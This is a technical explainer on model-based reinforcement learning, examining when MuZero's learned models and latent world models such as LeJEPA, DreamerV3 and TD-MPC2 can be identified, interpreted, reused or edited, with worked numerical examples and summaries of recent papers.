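MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts a single internal state even when the real next state is random. Suppose there is no discounting and a gamble leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model can merge the two into one internal state worth 5, which gives the gamble its correct value.

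Now let the agent stop for a payment of 4 after it sees where it has landed.

| Behaviour after the gamble | True value | Value in the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 5 | 5 |
| Always stop | 4 | 4 |
| Stop only in the bad state | 7 | Not available |

The best behaviour earns 4 in the bad state and 10 in the good one, for an average of 7. The merged model must use the same action in both states, so it values the gamble at 5. If the agent could take a guaranteed 6 instead, the planner would choose that and earn 1 less on average than the best behaviour. The model's update is correct for the value function (0, 10) but wrong for (4, 10), so a value-equivalence test that included both functions would detect the merger.

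The error can also go the other way. The figures in the table apply to an agent that stopped or continued at random during training. An agent that plays well continues only from the good state, so in its data every "continue" leads to a reward of 10 and every "stop" to a reward of 4. The merged model therefore learns that continuing always leads to 10. Its value output, trained on the real outcomes, correctly gives the merged state 7. But a search that goes one step past that state predicts 10, and may prefer the gamble to a certain reward of 8.

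*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows that the loss can be lower for a wrong model that merges two states than for the correct model. In its example, the environment moves to state A or C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse. The wrong model always moves to a single state B, where both actions give a reward of ½. The data come from random actions, and the loss is the squared error in the predicted reward.

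The true model draws A or C at random, independently of what happened in the environment. Half the time its draw doesn't match the environment's state and its reward is off by 1, so its average loss is ½. The wrong model is always off by ½, so its loss is ¼. More data doesn't change this. Going left in A and right in C earns 1, but the wrong model values this policy at ½.

If the program averaged the true model's predictions before comparing them, both models would have a loss of ¼, so the loss still couldn't be used to identify the true one. This is consistent with the bound of Grimm and colleagues, whose limit on the value error shrinks only as far as the loss can fall, and randomness in the environment keeps the loss above zero.

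### A false jackpot

In deterministic environments, unlimited data would remove this problem, but the amount needed can be enormous. Jiang's second example has $H$ steps, and the agent can go left or right at each. In the true environment, only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model keeps a record of all earlier actions, and its predictions match the environment for every action sequence except going right at every step, for which it predicts a reward of 100.

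An agent that chooses at random goes right $H$ times in a row with probability $(1/2)^H$. For 20 steps, that is about once in a million episodes. Without such an episode, the wrong model predicts every reward as well as the true one. A loss on the next state would reveal the error quickly, because the real state doesn't record the earlier actions. The reward loss would reveal it only with data on the whole sequence, even though the agent has tried both actions many times at each step.

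This example assumes a fixed dataset and a loss that contains only rewards. MuZero also has value targets, and it gathers new data as it learns. If its model falsely predicted the jackpot, the planner would try the sequence and get 0, and training would then correct the model. But if the model falsely predicted a low reward for a good sequence, planning would not favor that sequence, so the error could last much longer.

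### How well trained models evaluate other plans

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured such errors in agents trained in three deterministic environments: CartPole, Lunar Lander (where the agent lands a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They added up the discounted rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions and compared the total with what the real environment gave. This comparison leaves out the value output, so it directly tests the reward output on imagined states.

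For the policy that gathered the data, errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones, even though training had covered those lengths. The researchers then tested every possible action sequence of a fixed length (256 from each state in CartPole). The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error, and this seemed to become clearer with more training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the same agent learned later.

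To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the value output at the end of each path with random play inside the model. They ran the search with MuZero's predicted policy as a guide, and again with equal weight on all actions. They call the second version free search.

| | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
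| Longest horizon tested for the agent's own policy | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of sequences in the full test | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Free search in the learned model | Works partly, far below the true model | Fails | Fails |
| Guided search compared with the predicted policy alone | Better | Better | No better |

Guiding the search with the predicted policy saves time and can also reduce reward errors. In CartPole, paths in the guided search had smaller reward errors than those in the unguided search, because the policy favours actions that are common in the data. A planner can thus do well with a model that is wrong about most plans, as long as it rarely considers those plans.

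The test is harsher than MuZero's normal operation, which uses the value output in place of long imagined play. With its usual search, MuZero scored substantially higher than its predicted policy alone throughout training. In Go, search with the learned model performed as well as search with a perfect simulator, even with up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. The Go results come from guided search, so they don't show that the model is right about moves a strong player would never consider.

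### Decoding the internal states

When the loss doesn't specify what the internal states should contain, one can try to find out what they do contain by decoding them into observations. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the internal state. For the Atari games, they also used a consistency loss, which pulls the state predicted by the dynamics function towards the encoder's state for the actual next observation.

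In 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku, the reconstructions stayed close to the real game even after many imagined moves, though some stones were blurred or wrong. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, they stayed close for about five steps, the number used in training, and then got much worse. Positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reached, were also harder to decode.

These are not the states of an ordinary MuZero, because the reconstruction loss rewards states that contain the picture. The effect on play was mixed:

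| Game | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go (Elo rating) | 1,000 | 1,089 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| Breakout (score) | 383 | 359 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 3,733 | 4,529 |
| Pong (score) | 20.07 | 19.65 |

The researchers conclude that the decoder makes no significant difference overall. With one model of each kind per game, the gaps could be due to chance. If the researchers are right, a network can play well whether its states contain the whole observation or were never trained to contain it, so we can't infer which kind of state a network has from how well it plays.

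A failed reconstruction is also weak evidence that the latent state lacks the missing information. In Breakout, the decoder often left out the ball, though an agent scoring 359 must be tracking it. The ball covers only a few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the reconstruction loss.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted internal states for the mountain car task and found states with similar values close together. The network could be organising its states by value or by how the car moves. The two are hard to separate in mountain car because positions a few moves apart also have similar values.

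Consistency losses address a problem that *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls coordinate misalignment. The paper proves that a MuZero-style method can learn a nearly optimal controller for linear systems with quadratic costs. But the encoder and the transition model can end up using different coordinates, because rotating or reflecting a state need not change its cost.

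Suppose the state is a position on a line, an action adds to it, and the cost is the square of the position. The correct transition from $z$ with action $u$ is $z + u$, but a model could learn $-(z + u)$:

| | True position | True cost | Model's position | Model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| After action +1 | 3 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| After action −3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

The error appears in two-step predictions but not in one-step predictions. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend multi-step prediction or some other way of aligning the coordinates. MuZero's loss already covers five steps, so it would detect this reflection.

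A consistency loss makes the encoder and the transition model use the same coordinates, but it doesn't determine which ones. Theorems that narrow down the coordinates need extra assumptions about the environment.

In random environments, such a loss can even encourage merging. A deterministic model can't predict whether the gamble will lead to the state worth 0 or the one worth 10, so the consistency error is smaller if the encoder gives both the same internal state. Jiang explains that, with losses of this kind in general, an encoder that also defines its own prediction targets can make them easier to predict by discarding information. The value loss counteracts this by pushing the encoder to distinguish the two states. Holding the target state fixed during each update also weakens the incentive to merge them.

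### Reading, reusing and editing MuZero's rewards

MuZero's supervised reward output is much easier to interpret than a value iteration network's reward map. Given a screen image and a sequence of actions, MuZero predicts rewards in the game's own units. If the agent often plays that sequence, training has checked these predictions against real rewards. For other sequences, a reader needs a simulator to check them, like the one He and colleagues used, or has to trust that the network generalises.

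MuZero can search plans that could never occur in a real game, because it excludes illegal moves only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the model would return a next state and a value for an illegal chess move, and these could not be checked against any recorded game. The search avoids such moves because the predicted policy has learned to give them almost no probability.

Reusing the reward output is harder because it takes an internal state as input. A second MuZero trained on the same game could store the same information in different planes, and the first one's reward output would then return meaningless rewards for the second one's states. Reusing the reward output therefore requires bringing along the encoder and usually the transition model.

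Editing is further complicated because a path's score combines the rewards inside the tree with a value at its end. Suppose an event in a game gives a reward of 10, and an editor changes the reward output to predict −10 for it. The path's score includes the −10 if the event lies inside the tree, but still includes the old +10 if the event lies just beyond it, because the value output was trained on the original rewards. The agent may therefore approach the event until it comes within reach of the search, and then turn away. The predicted policy also still guides the search towards the old behaviour.

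To make the edit consistent, the editor would have to retrain the value and policy outputs on the new rewards. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that reruns the search on stored games to produce fresh targets, could do this retraining without new games if the editor also changed the stored rewards. In Go, chess and shogi, the editor would have to start with the recorded game results, because the reward output was never trained.

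## Latent world models: when an encoder and a transition model can be identified

MuZero's loss has a term for its predicted rewards but none for its internal states. Many newer latent world models add a consistency loss on the states, like the one Guei and colleagues used for Atari games. This is weaker than grounding, because the encoder that produces the target is also learning, and it leaves the states' coordinates partly undetermined.

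### A quarter turn that changes no plan

As with MuZero, we can apply an invertible map $T$ to the states of any latent planner and change its other parts to match. The new transition model applies $T^{-1}$, then the original transition, then $T$, and the new reward function applies $T^{-1}$ before computing the reward. The new planner's state is therefore always $T$ applied to the original planner's state. Every action sequence has the same total reward in both planners, so both choose the same plan.

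Suppose an agent walks on a flat floor and its reward is its distance east of a marker. The first planner encodes the agent's position as (east, north), and its reward function returns the first coordinate. The second planner rotates every state 90 degrees anticlockwise, so $(u,v)$ becomes $(-v,u)$. It represents an agent at $(2,1)$ as $(-1,2)$.

| Step | First planner's state | Reward | Second planner's state | Reward from its own function | Reward from the first planner's function |
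|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | (3, 1) | 3 | (−1, 3) | 3 | −1 |
| North | (2, 2) | 2 | (−2, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| West | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| South | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Both planners go east, but the second planner's first axis measures distance south. Anyone who reads that axis as "east" will therefore see no change when the agent steps east. If an engineer moves the first planner's reward function into the second planner, the agent will go south.

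Experiments with trained agents show the same problem. According to *R3L* (2024), agents trained with different random seeds or settings develop distinct latent representations, so one agent's encoder doesn't work with another's controller. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) makes such combinations possible by mapping one latent space to the other. These controllers choose actions directly, but a reward function trained on one agent's latent states would be mismatched with another agent's encoder in the same way.

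### Fixing the encoder up to a rotation

A loss on predicted states is lower for some choices of $T$ than for others, even when the predictions are no better. For example, dividing all states by 10 divides the squared error by 100. An encoder that always outputs the same state has no error, a failure researchers call collapse.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* analyses LeJEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the encoding of an observation instead of the observation itself. Its loss combines the squared distance between the encodings of two related observations, such as consecutive video frames, with a term that prevents collapse by pushing the encoder's outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has variance 1 in every direction.

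The main theorem assumes that the true state also has a standard Gaussian distribution, and that each coordinate's next value is $\rho$ times its current value plus independent noise, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The observation may depend nonlinearly on the state. Every encoder that reaches the minimum loss then outputs $Qz$, where $z$ is the true state and $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

The proof compares how strongly different features correlate from one observation to the next. With the variance fixed, a smaller distance between consecutive values means a higher correlation. A true coordinate has a correlation of $\rho$ with its next value, while quadratic features have $\rho^2$ and cubic ones $\rho^3$. For $\rho = 0.9$, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.729. Any nonlinear component in the encoder therefore increases this distance. Among linear maps, the Gaussian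 constraint allows only rotations and reflections, and it can't distinguish between them because they all leave an isotropic Gaussian unchanged.

In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout recovered the true state with an $R^2$ above 0.999 for up to 2,048 dimensions. A second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent coordinates and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

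Realistic data can violate the assumptions badly. The researchers trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. A linear readout recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95 when the angles were sampled from a suitable Gaussian process. With images from a goal-directed agent's episodes, the angles never linearly explained more than half of the variance in the encoder's output. Those episodes violated several assumptions at once, so the comparison doesn't show which violation mattered most.

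### Costs in learned coordinates

The remaining rotation is often harmless for planning. Another theorem in the same paper covers costs that don't change when the states rotate, such as the squared distance to a goal if the same encoder produces both the state and the goal. In Reacher, the researchers planned straight lines between 30 random pairs of start and goal images. With the encoder trained on Gaussian samples, the paths were about as short as those planned with the true joint angles. The encoder trained on the agent's episodes gave longer paths.

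The paper also counts quadratic costs with weights chosen in the learned coordinates as safe. This is true only in the sense that the planner still minimises the cost it was given, which may not be the cost the engineer intended. Suppose the engineer wants east–west errors to count four times as much as north–south errors, and puts weights of 4 and 1 on the two learned axes. After the quarter turn, north–south errors count four times as much as east–west errors.

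According to the appendix, the planning theorem concerns only the encoder. The effects of actions must still be learned from data, and the transition model and cost must use the same coordinates as the encoder. The reflected transition model that Tian and colleagues warned about does not meet this last requirement.

### Adding a transition model

LeJEPA has no transition model. Adding one creates a new risk that the encoder could distort the states and a flexible transition model could learn to predict the distorted version. In a small test with eight dimensions, adding a learned predictor made almost no difference to how well the states were recovered, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

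*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* does cover it, for worlds in which

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \text{noise}.$$

The encoder's output again has to be standard Gaussian, and the loss compares the next encoding with the transition model's prediction $F(h(x_t),a_t)$, where $h$ is the encoder and $x_t$ the observation. At every minimum,

$$h(x_t) = Qz_t, \qquad F(y,a) = QAQ^\top y + QBa.$$

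The same $Q$ appears in both parts, so they share coordinates. The second formula gives only the average next state, so a planner that needs to weigh risks would have to learn the noise separately.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- **Invertible observations.** Each observation must contain the whole state. A single image of a moving cart doesn't, because it shows no velocity.
- **Linear Gaussian dynamics.** States and actions must have a joint Gaussian distribution, and each must affect the next state linearly.
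- **Separated predictable signals.** For each direction in the state space, consider the share of the next state's variance that the current state and action predict. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest.
- **Enough variation in actions.** In any given state, the data must contain some variation in every direction of action.

The condition on predictable signals keeps curved features out of the encoder. No curved feature can be more predictable than the square of the largest predictable share, and the condition ensures that every true direction is. It is hard to meet when some quantities are much steadier than others. If one is 99% predictable, all the others must be more than 98% predictable.

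The researchers tested this condition with two-dimensional states and four nonlinear ways of turning states into observations. One direction always had a share of 0.6, so the condition required the other's share to exceed 0.36. They varied this second share from 0.1 to 0.6 and trained five networks per setting, each on 100,000 transitions. Errors in both the states and the transitions fell smoothly as it rose, with no jump at 0.36. The condition is therefore sufficient for recovery but apparently stricter than necessary.

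### Why actions have to vary

Data from a fixed policy can hide what actions do. Suppose the true rule is that the next position equals the current position plus the action, and the policy always moves halfway back to zero. At position 2 it always chooses −1. These three models all fit its data:

| Model of the next position | Prediction at 2 for the usual action, −1 | Prediction at 2 for action +1 |
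|---|---|---|
| Position + action (true) | 1 | 3 |
| Half the position; actions do nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Minus the action; position has no effect | 1 | −1 |

If the action is always $Kz$, the data determine only the sum $A + BK$. An error in $B$ can therefore cancel an error in $A$, as errors can in the reward chain, but here both matrices belong to the transition model. More data from the same policy wouldn't help separate them, but a little random variation in the actions would.

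That variation makes the model identifiable in principle, but when it is small, the model can still have large errors. For policies that add random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the usual action, the paper constructs a model whose extra squared error is $\delta$ on the policy's own actions but $\delta/\sigma^2$ on actions that vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the second error is 25 times the first. This example shows how large the error can be, and a trained model may do better.

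The researchers raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, adjusting the policy so that the overall spread of the actions stayed the same and only the variation within each state changed. At $\sigma = 0$, the models predicted the policy's own actions accurately but made large errors on a broader set of actions. These errors shrank as $\sigma$ rose, while the encoder remained accurate.

They also had a planner choose among 210 six-step action sequences to try to reach each of 180 attainable goals. When the actions in the training data had varied little, the planner often chose a sequence that ended far from where the model predicted. With enough variation, this error almost disappeared. So low prediction error on recorded behaviour is poor evidence that a model can compare plans, as He and colleagues also found with MuZero.

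### Identifying single axes

The theorems so far leave a rotation undetermined, and most rotations mix the axes. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a cup without moving a nearby knife. If a learned axis mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a change along that axis moves both objects.

No test on the distribution of the states can detect this mixing, so Zheng and colleagues look at how the observations depend on each axis. Suppose the cup affects sensors 1 and 2, and the knife affects sensors 2 and 3. With one axis for the cup and one for the knife, there are four links between axes and sensors. After a 45-degree rotation, each axis affects all three sensors, which gives six links. The method searches for the rotation with the fewest links. It can start from a trained encoder and needs no labels or image reconstruction.

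Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every axis up to order and sign if the encoder is already correct up to a rotation, no two true coordinates affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and the coordinates' effects don't cancel. The second condition can fail in simple cases, such as pictures of a single dot that can appear anywhere, because moving the dot east and moving it north affect the same set of pixels across the data.

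The method also cannot rule out the quarter turn in the floor example, because that turn only swaps two axes and reverses one of them. A reward function from another planner would therefore still send the agent south. Each axis has a clear meaning, but someone still has to find out what it is and which way the axis points, for instance by moving the agent and watching how the numbers change.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses actions to separate the axes, and its theorem allows nonlinear dynamics. For $d$ coordinates, the theorem requires $2d+1$ actions that change the transitions in sufficiently different ways, so two coordinates require five actions. Observations must again be invertible, each coordinate must have its own independent noise, and training must reach the best possible loss. The learned axes then match the true ones up to order and an invertible, possibly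 nonlinear rescaling of each axis, so equal steps along a learned axis may not be equal steps in the world.

In the Gaussian model that Liu and colleagues use in practice, their condition can hold only if actions change the amount of noise as well as the average next state. Linear worlds with constant noise fail it, however varied the actions are, so this result is not simply a more general version of the theorem for linear worlds. The two results are consistent, because the earlier theorem shows that every rotation reaches the same minimum loss in those worlds.

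### Predicting the action from the change

Another way to prevent collapse is to train a third network to infer which action led from one state to the next. If the encoder always output the same state, the action would be impossible to infer. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) adds this network's inverse-dynamics loss to the usual prediction loss and imposes no distribution on the states.

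In a test of the method on images of a dot that moves by the chosen displacement, the encoder had 64 outputs, but nearly all of the variation lay in two dimensions, which formed a rotated map of the dot's position. When the images also included a second dot that moved at random, the encoder left it out. In all four variants with more dots, the encoder used as many dimensions as the actions controlled.

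Dropping information about whatever the agent can't control is useful for some tasks and harmful for others. If the second dot were a pedestrian, no reward function defined on these states could penalise hitting it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse-dynamics loss to divide the states into controllable and uncontrollable parts, which could preserve information about things the agent can't control.

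Ivashkov and colleagues point out that existing identifiability theorems for inverse dynamics don't cover their setting. A small example shows why looking at one step may not be enough. Twelve rooms form a circle, and the agent moves one room clockwise or anticlockwise. An encoder that outputs the room number's remainder after division by 3 minimizes both losses, since the change in the remainder reveals the action, and the current remainder and the action determine the next remainder. But it gives rooms 1, 4, 7 and 10 the same output, so no reward function of that output can single out room 1.

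Training the encoder to predict the first action from states several steps apart would reveal this flaw. Three steps clockwise and three steps anticlockwise lead to different rooms with the same remainder, so the encoder's output no longer reveals the first action. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses these longer gaps and proves that its method finds the controllable part of the state, given unlimited data and actions that cover that part well and don't depend on the irrelevant part. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gave a counterexample in which the method fails, and showed that adding a latent transition model fixes the method.

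*No Gaussian Required* (2026) trains the encoder so that each action can be picked out from the others in the batch using its encoded transition. A collapsed encoder provably fails at this too. But in the circle of rooms, an encoder that kept only the remainder would still succeed, so preventing collapse is not enough to identify the state.

### Tests on trained world models

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested how closely current systems come to these ideals. It calls a latent model faithful if different true states have different encodings, and if predicting in latent space gives the same result as acting in the world and then encoding. Any invertible change of latent coordinates preserves both properties, so a faithful model can still have axes that are hard to interpret.

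They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, with either images or the true state as input. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from rewards, while LeWorldModel learns only to predict, and plans afterwards. They then ran each model forward on recorded actions and compared its predicted states with the encodings of what actually happened.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. Models trained on images did worse than those trained on true states. In CartPole, their predictions diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Separate networks could read positions from the internal states with errors mostly 0–7% of a chance baseline, but the errors for velocities, which a single image doesn't show, were 3–22%.

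The recorded actions came from a random policy, which behaves differently from a trained agent. Some of the errors may therefore come from too little variation in the training actions, and the models' predictions may be more accurate for the actions that the trained agents choose. That would explain the high rewards, but it wouldn't make the models safe to use with a new reward function, which may call for unfamiliar actions.

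### When the reward learns only through the planner

None of these theorems covers a reward that the system learns from the planner's output. Suppose, though, that all the conditions hold and training has fixed the encoder and the transition model up to one shared rotation. What follows for the reward depends on its training target:

- If the loss compares predicted rewards with measured ones, the reward function is fixed on the states in the data, expressed in the rotated coordinates.
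- If the target is the value of every state under a fixed policy, and the designer sets the discount, only one reward per state fits, as in the reward chain with known transitions.
- If the target is behaviour, the problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning again, and the reward keeps at least the freedom that Cao and colleagues described.
- If the layers between the reward and the planner are also trainable, the sign can be free as well.

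The theorems may also not apply under joint training, because they describe the minimum of the prediction loss alone. If gradients from the planner reach the encoder too, training minimises a sum of losses, whose minimum may be different. A designer can avoid this by training the encoder and transition model first and then freezing them, but the encoder then can't adapt to the planner.

Even then, the guarantees assume unlimited data. Both main papers bound the error when training does not reach the exact minimum, but neither gives the number of observations a network needs to get close to that minimum.
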